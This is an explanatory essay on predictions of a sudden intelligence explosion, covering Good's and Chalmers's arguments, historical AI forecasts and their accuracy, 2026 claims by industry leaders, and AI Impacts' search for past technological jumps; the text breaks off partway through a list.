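# Predictions of a sudden intelligence explosion, and how minds behave in groups

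## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does the single-leap version assume?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines improve machine intelligence faster and faster, because each gain speeds up the next. The statistician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s, and philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have argued since then about whether it could happen. The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. "Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any person, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

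In the best-known version of the idea, the single leap, one machine passes some threshold, improves itself within months (or days, or in some tellings hours) and pulls far ahead of everyone else. This version assumes both that intelligence would grow quickly and that the growth would happen in one mind. These are separate claims, and an argument that growth would be fast doesn't necessarily show that it would happen in one mind.

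### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest took him two sentences. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
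3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine itself, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that next machine, and to each one after it.
6. Conclusion: machine intelligence climbs from generation to generation and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left steps 4 and 5 implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out in *The Singularity* (2010) and also divided the argument into three premises that a critic can attack separately: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond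 a mouse.

One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise is that blind variation and selection produced human-level intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. For the second, he relied on the fact that people can usually improve a technique once they have it. Brain emulation is one exception, because a more accurate copy of a human brain would not by itself exceed the human level. The third premise is Good's loop. Chalmers allowed generous time for each step, with AI arriving "within centuries" and each later step following "within decades". He also exempted cases in which something stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

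Good (1962) gave an earlier version of the argument, based on cost. He supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The explosion in this version depends on a guess that exceptional intelligence would cost only a little more than ordinary intelligence.

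Good's definition is also stricter than his loop requires, because it includes superiority in every intellectual activity, while the loop depends only on skill at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could in principle start the process if it could improve itself, although he thought it far from obvious that such systems exist.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

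Writers often call all this "the singularity", a word with at least three meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one for each.

Good used "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop. The core claim is that minds that can improve minds will use each improvement to make the next. The strong form of the claim is that the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

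The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the singularity as a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described it as a point where "our models must be discarded". In the strong version of this claim, nobody can foresee what a mind smarter than all people would do. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who knew where it would move would have to play at its level. The strong version probably claims too much. A contributor to the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* replied that people might still draw some simple conclusions about how such minds would behave without understanding their thoughts.

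The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean smooth exponential change. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) says that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite even when the curve looks vertical to the people living through it. *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, defines the Singularity as a period rather than a moment. Kurzweil also held, though, that the growth rate itself rises. By his count, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

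The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims collide. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge, because the forecast should be impossible, and also contradicts Good, because progress should by then have left the old curve. Evidence for smooth exponential growth is thus not evidence for a sudden leap, although popular accounts often use it that way. (Chalmers used "singularity" for Good's loop. In current usage "intelligence explosion" is the clearer name for that, which leaves "singularity" for the point beyond which change becomes too fast or too strange to predict.)

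### The assumptions inside the single leap

Good's loop does not yield the single-leap picture without help. The picture needs five assumptions:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, which systems have more or less of.
2. More computing capability yields more of it.
3. Gains feed back into further gains without strongly diminishing returns.
4. The change is abrupt.
5. It happens in one system.

Chalmers admitted that his argument assumes intelligence is something that can be compared across systems, and he then showed how to do without that assumption. Suppose systems with more of some ability G are proportionately better at building systems with G. Programming might be an example. G could then explode, and so could any ability that rises with it. Certain kinds of reasoning may well rise with programming skill, whereas wisdom or the capacity to be happy may not. On this account, an explosion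 could occur even if there is no single thing called intelligence, but it would be uneven, and how much it mattered would depend on which abilities rose with G.

Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that doubles with every generation, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, looks explosive, while the logarithm of the same score rises in equal steps. Chalmers responded by accepting only scales that agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence, which is sensible but leaves a good deal to judgement.

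Faster computing does not necessarily produce greater intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter called a rapid increase in computational resources a "speed explosion" and reserved "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. To see how a speed explosion could happen, suppose that human-level AIs design processors and need two years of working time to double processor speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Physics would stop the series at some point, but even the full series would only make the same minds faster, not cleverer. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Intelligence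 might also grow without faster hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "software" explosion, in which better programs alone keep progress accelerating, with no improvement in chips.

Chalmers named the crucial claim the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail through diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% gain produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed. If every generation instead gains 10%, the forty-ninth passes a hundred times the original level, the multiple Chalmers used to illustrate superintelligence. Both series satisfy Good's steps 4 and 5, because each machine designs a better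 one. Whether an explosion follows therefore depends largely on the size of the successive gains, which Good's argument does not determine. The equation economists use for this question is covered later, along with the evidence on its terms.

Strong returns do not make the change abrupt, either. If each of those forty-nine generations took two years to build, the hundredfold rise would last 98 years. It becomes sudden only if the generations also get shorter. Even then, there may be no discontinuity, meaning a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. The explainer site AISafety.info cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a "slow takeoff", meaning growth that speeds up without a break and eventually becomes extremely fast. Forethought distinguishes improvements in software, which have the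 shortest time lags, from improvements in chip design and from building more chip factories, which has the longest. An explosion that needed all three would have to wait for the factories to be built.

The assumption of a single system has the least support in Good's argument, which describes a line of successive machines but does not specify how many such lines exist at once. Hutter, who took the explosion seriously, assumed a society of interacting agents from the start. Vinge listed large computer networks, together with their users, among the things that might "wake up", and expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components. Even Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden and local takeoff, treated "local versus distributed" explosions as a separate question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

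His long-standing opponent on this point is the economist Robin Hanson, who expects change to be very fast but gradual and spread out. By Hanson's figures, which Hutter cites, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years under farming, and has doubled every fifteen years since industrialization. Another such shift might bring a doubling every month or even every week. Growth at that pace would overturn ordinary life within a year, but it could be spread across thousands of firms and millions of machines, none of them far ahead of the rest. It is also conceivable that one machine would draw slowly ahead of all others over several decades. Speed therefore does not settle whether to expect one mind or many, and that question needs separate treatment.

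### How current AI systems work

The older authors wrote about machines that did not exist. Later evidence comes from language models, and the way they work affects how the assumptions apply.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text by having it predict the next fragment of a word, comparing the prediction with the actual text, and changing the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. To generate text, the finished model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on good answers and on people's ratings turns this predictor into a usable assistant.

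The numbers in a language model ordinarily stay fixed during use, so the model does not become more capable merely by running. At present, "self-improvement" means that models help to produce a new model, which has its own training run.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually give it problems with checkable solutions, such as in mathematics or programming, and strengthen the patterns that led to correct results. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal. The model writes a command, such as a web search or code to run, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends. A swarm is a group of many agents, often copies of one model, that work on a shared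 task at the same time.

The phrase "one system" is ambiguous because AI models can be copied. A developer can run one trained model as thousands of separate processes, each with a different task and different input. These could count as one system because they share the same weights (the numbers set in training), or as thousands because each follows its own train of thought.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Developers can use it for a larger training run, longer chains of reasoning or more copies, and these uses compete. In *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a June 2026 explainer in Hindustan Times, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that data centres must divide limited capacity between paying customers, training future models and open-ended research. The article also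 calls access to compute the most important physical limit on the speed of self-improvement, because newer models still need more of it than their predecessors.

### Two measures of capability

Two measures recur in the debate over whether AI progress is speeding up. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. The ECI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, because any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. Fitting a statistical model to the known results gives each AI system one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, so systems can be compared even if they never took the same tests. The second measure is the AECI, an internal version of the ECI kept by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

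The index thus treats intelligence as a single quantity, the first assumption of the single-leap picture, as a working simplification. It also has the same problem with units. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 20% more intelligent than one that scores 125, and a straight line on the index does not by itself show that the underlying abilities grow at a steady pace.

The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, has a more tangible unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR establishes this time for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. Agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Hindustan Times reported that, by this measure, Anthropic's models in early 2025 could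 complete tasks that took human engineers a little under an hour, and that by June 2026 its latest systems managed tasks of more than a working day. The agent may finish much sooner than a person would. At the 50% level, it also fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate.

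## Where did the expectation come from, and how have its dates fared?

Researchers predicted when human-level machines would arrive decades before anyone could measure progress towards them. Almost every date set before 1980 has passed without such a machine. That record alone does not show that later forecasts are wrong, because the forecasters reasoned in different ways, and some did not make exactly the predictions that people now quote against them.

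### Von Neumann's remark and the first dates

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir published in 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. They had discussed the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching some essential singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam was paraphrasing, and he admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam 1957) that he had written the memoir's first draft in haste. The remark gives no date for the singularity and doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge, who quoted it in 1993, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

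The dates came from the founders of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell told an audience of operations researchers that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". With their colleague J. C. Shaw they had written a program that found proofs for mathematical theorems, and they believed it gave them the elements of a theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb by which people solve problems that have no fixed procedure. Simon conceded in the same lecture that examples of such programs were "still very few". He and Newell nevertheless made four predictions for the following ten years, with these results:

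- A computer would be world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI was claiming that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If the claim holds, this prediction came true nearly sixty years late.
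- Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, but the outcome depends on which critics one asks.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". The last phrase makes this one very hard to fail.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) draws the lesson that the people with the most expertise may be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties. Simon, however, stood by his predictions. When a philosopher wrote to ask for the source of the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.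 That is defensible only if the predictions were meant to name things machines would eventually do, because their dates were wrong.

In 1960, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that in the surrounding passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact. Simon was describing a new division of labour rather than machines far more capable than their makers, but his forecast had still not come true by 1980.

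Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. This forecast contains almost all of the single-leap picture, and its deadline was 1978.

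Minsky denied having said it, and there is good reason to believe him. Muehlhauser found that Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot in the article, remembered many invented quotations and no demonstration of the robot during Darrach's visits. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. However, the earliest endorsement of that range by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so Minsky's opinion in 1970 remains uncertain. Darrach reported that other researchers wanted fifteen years instead of eight, but that forecast would also have been wrong.

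I. J. Good attached dates to his own argument and revised them several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. This assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 and a cost of about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he settled on 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date moved about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970, and the 1970 range, the widest, ended in 2004.

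Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. Those 50 years ended in 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, though the largest single group, which expected a longer wait, was not.

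By then optimism had already faded. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding around 1973, and the British government ended support at all but two universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Muehlhauser concludes from his reading of the histories that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that hold specialists' knowledge of a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers therefore made most of their promises of human-level machines between 1956 and 1973, rather than continuously since the 1950s, as is commonly said.

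### From computer hardware to the brain

Later forecasters tried to calculate the dates. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones. He expected a general theory of problem solving first, in 1 to 50 years but more probably 2 to 25. Five to ten years after that, one machine would be able to work usefully on its own improvement, and another would be able to read almost any English text and use what it read. Machines would come close to human problem solving in selected fields a few years later, and would equal the whole community of computer scientists after roughly another decade.

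He then modelled what would happen next. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on AI computers, in units of what it costs at the start to match the human community. Solomonoff wrote:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* (spending adds machine researchers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper)
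- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac* (computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers)

Computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years, which sets *A* at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Together the two equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. The squared term makes *c* grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending buys computing power equal to a tenth of the human community's at the starting price (*R* = 0.1), this takes about 11 years.

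Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only a hundredfold growth. He put the hardware for one brain at $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains would cost $100 billion, and he expected the price to fall a thousandfold in forty years. The countdown would then start in 2025 and end around 2036, if the software was ready. He also assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, which is far from obvious. In an afterthought, he argued that one large machine would be much more productive than separate scientists with the same total capacity, because its parts could share everything while people have to talk.

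He expected machines to take in nearly any English text only after there was a general theory of problem solving. Language models can now do this, though no such theory is in common use. He correctly expected that a machine would have to learn English, because he thought programming every nuance by hand was hopeless.

The roboticist Hans Moravec tied the arrival of AI to hardware most closely. While working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he saw that the available machines were far too slow even for simple stereo vision. McCarthy, his adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec therefore estimated how many operations per second would match a brain, and when that much computing power would be affordable. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) records how both estimates later changed.

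| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-scale effort | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

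Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* was among the boldest of these, predicting human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The last estimate in the table has the clearest derivation, given in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec had got a tenth of that when he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. The method assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina.

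Much of the hardware arrived on time. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations per second, ten times the figure Moravec had wanted by about 2000. Virginia Tech reached that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. But none of this hardware produced human-level intelligence. Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers did not have access to such machines and had been stuck at a million operations per second until about 1990. In 2004 his own company was building vehicles that ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

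The hardware came later than Solomonoff expected. He had predicted that computing power equal to a brain's would cost several hundred thousand dollars by 2005. At Virginia Tech's price, it cost $6 million using Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's power and $60 million using his 1990s estimate. By the late 2010s, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could perform ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, so the $10,000 machine Moravec forecast in the mid-1980s arrived early, if those operations are comparable with his.

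In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's highest figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Graphics cards on sale in 2023 fell short by a factor of ten or more. His dates for intelligence are still in the future. In his 2005 book he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he repeated both predictions in 2024.

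Even an exact hardware forecast is not enough to predict when AI will arrive, because AI may also need new ideas. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates progress that comes from steady work and money ("grind") from progress that needs new ideas ("insight"). Forecasters predict grind tolerably well, the best example being the falling cost of computing. Insight is harder to predict, which is why nobody can say when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. The argument that brain-sized hardware will lead to AI therefore works only if no insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never argued for that assumption.

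Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* argued that AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In the published exchange between Moravec and Hanson (1998), Robin Hanson objected: if the median researcher's computer sets the pace, why not buy supercomputers for a few researchers and dismiss the rest? Moravec thought that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, while most intuition is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast processors. Language models, which depend on vast bodies of text and enormous amounts of computing, fit that description better than anything built in the 1960s. They do not support his dates, however, because he estimated the speed needed to run a mind, whereas much of the calculation behind a language model goes into training it, which his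 method did not estimate.

### Vinge's window

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He explained that he gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had noticed that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such intelligence within thirty years.

His reasoning also started from hardware, but he expected the software to take longer. He thought devising it would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so machines would "wake up" only after computers had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He reported that experts disagreed widely about when that would be. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's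 power, and another suspected that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

Vinge also described what failure would look like, which few forecasters do. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no runaway. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but chips with many parallel processors kept total performance rising. His sign of failure therefore did not appear in the form he described. The first half of his window passed without the event, and the window stays open until the end of 2030. Bostrom's similar forecast, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued from estimates of the brain's computing power and hardware trends that superhuman AI would arrive within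 the first third of the century, a deadline a few years after Vinge's.

### How the idea acquired a community

Good, Solomonoff and Vinge had readers but no movement until the 1990s, when the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, discussed life extension, space settlement and machine intelligence on an internet mailing list. Its members knew about the earlier failed predictions. One of them posted *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* to the list because so many people there were making predictions of their own.

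Yudkowsky took part in those discussions and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute first aimed to build a beneficial superintelligence and later concentrated on the dangers. It ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, then took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which worked on some of the same questions. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the argument in academic form and reached a large readership.

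The community and the companies overlapped from the start. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 summit. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly recommended Bostrom's book before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. People who had taken the theory of an intelligence explosion seriously, or had at least read about it, were now running laboratories that might test it.

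The scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, came out of this setting. It describes month by month how AI agents take over programming and then AI research, and how superintelligence follows in 2027. Unlike older forecasts, which mostly named only a distant year, a monthly scenario includes intermediate predictions that can turn out wrong before the main event is due. Armstrong and Sotala had recommended that forecasters make such interim predictions to test their overall judgement.

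Members of a close community, however, read the same essays and argue on the same mailing lists, so their opinions count for less as evidence than the same number of independent ones. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The idea had less support outside the community. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% considered the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% unlikely or quite unlikely.

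### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began speaking of the singularity in the present tense. Altman had written in January 2025 that he was near the singularity but unsure on which side, and in an essay that June that takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Musk had been saying the same since January. Hassabis was a little more reserved and placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

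These statements differ more than they seem to. Altman also described the change as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's meaning and does not support predictions of a sudden leap. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is nearer to Good's feedback loop. Axios noted in August 2026 that the industry had only parts of that loop. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

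The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collected the replies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Nvidia sells the chips that the laboratories run on, so commercial interest does not explain every position in this dispute. It is still fair to ask whether it influences companies that raise money on the prospect of self-improving AI.

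The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had explained what they meant. He is right, and would be even if AI were improving very fast. He also pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. This argument is weaker because it concerns how well companies use AI, while Good's loop would run inside laboratories, possibly long before it changed ordinary work. Marcus also predicted that if later generations ever call a single moment the singularity, it will not come in this decade, which would leave almost no time for it within Vinge's window.

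Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the comparison itself, arguing that people and machines can't be placed on a single scale because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They were objecting to the treatment of intelligence as one quantity, but Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need that assumption.

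Bostrom was more careful than the executives. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but stressed that current systems cannot learn continually. He likened working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing. If the comparison is apt, an uneventful daily life is no evidence of whether the line has been crossed, and the claim that it has been crossed means little yet because it is compatible with everything people can observe.

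### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Individual predictions prove little, since anyone can pick out embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and recorded whether the forecaster had relevant expertise.

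The experts' dates commonly differed from one another by fifty years. Expert and non-expert predictions also looked similar. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to timeline forecasts and that recent forecasts might well contain the same errors as older ones.

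Research on expert judgement gives a reason to expect poor forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Experts do well at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. The arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, and a forecaster who says "twenty years" may have to wait that long to find out.

The study's summary can hide its limits. One person decided how to interpret vague phrases such as "during this century". The fifteen failed forecasts are a small and unrepresentative sample, because only forecasts with dates before 2012 could be counted as failures. The habit of saying "about twenty years" also doesn't show that the latest forecast is wrong, since someone who repeats it every year will be wrong for decades and then right. Forecasts made around 2012 that follow this pattern give dates between 2028 and 2037.

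Forecasters have also predicted some advances too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years predicted for particular tasks with the years AI systems managed them. The forecast for writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, was 2026, but AI did it in 2021. The forecast for answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert was also 2026. The magazine counted that as done in 2022, along with giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. Other forecasts were too early. Forecasters had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but it had done neither when the magazine drew up its table.

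The founders overestimated progress towards general intelligence by decades, while later forecasters underestimated progress in language and programming by four or five years and overestimated it in handling clothes. Because the errors run in both directions, a simple correction such as adding thirty years to every date isn't justified. The underestimates matter disproportionately for an intelligence explosion because AI research depends partly on programming.

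### Is it a religious idea?

Some critics think the dates have little to do with evidence. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted years tended to fall around each colleague's seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, built on her finding to propose that people predict a favourable future technology for the latest date at which they could still live to enjoy it. He called this the "Maes–Garreau law", after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. On this view, people who predict superintelligence expect a "rapture of the nerds" that will arrive just in time to save them from death.

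Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so the excess is small. The result counts against the law as Kelly worded it, but does not rule out a looser tendency to expect AI at some point before one's death. The test also concerned human-level AI, whereas Maes had asked about copying minds, in which forecasters have a more obvious personal stake.

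Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued more broadly in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers reproduce the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which a new world is about to replace a flawed one and people will enter it in perfected bodies. In their version, software replaces the perfected body. The predictions do resemble apocalyptic belief. Vinge wrote of the end of the human era, and Darrach's article ends its story of self-educating machines with the hope that they might keep people as pets. Geraci's reading also helps explain why the expectation survived so many missed dates, since believers in other prophecies have often set new dates too.

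But the motive behind a belief does not settle whether it is true. Someone who hopes for a superintelligence out of fear of death may be right that one is coming, and someone who dismisses the idea may be moved by an equally strong wish for life to go on as before. Moving a predicted date back is ambiguous evidence too, because an honest forecaster will also do so after learning that a problem is harder than it looked. Moravec showed his calculations when he moved his date, so others could check them, and Vinge named in advance a trend that would count against his forecast. These practices don't make a forecast correct, but they make it easier to test than most prophecies.

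## How often does technology advance in a single leap?

Forecasters who expected machine intelligence to advance in a single leap rarely asked how often other technologies had done so. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It found that large ones happen but are uncommon, even in a sample biased towards them.

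### The search for past jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, from people hoping for a cash reward, and from an image search for graphs with an abrupt rise. The researchers then looked for measures they could track over time, such as how much cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They often found no usable data, and ended up with 38 trends.

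The researchers at AI Impacts converted every jump into years so that they could compare technologies as different as ships and explosives. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the development came 95 years early. By this rule, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a jump. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

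Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that produced a large and robust jump:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (size of ships)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (speed of a short message)
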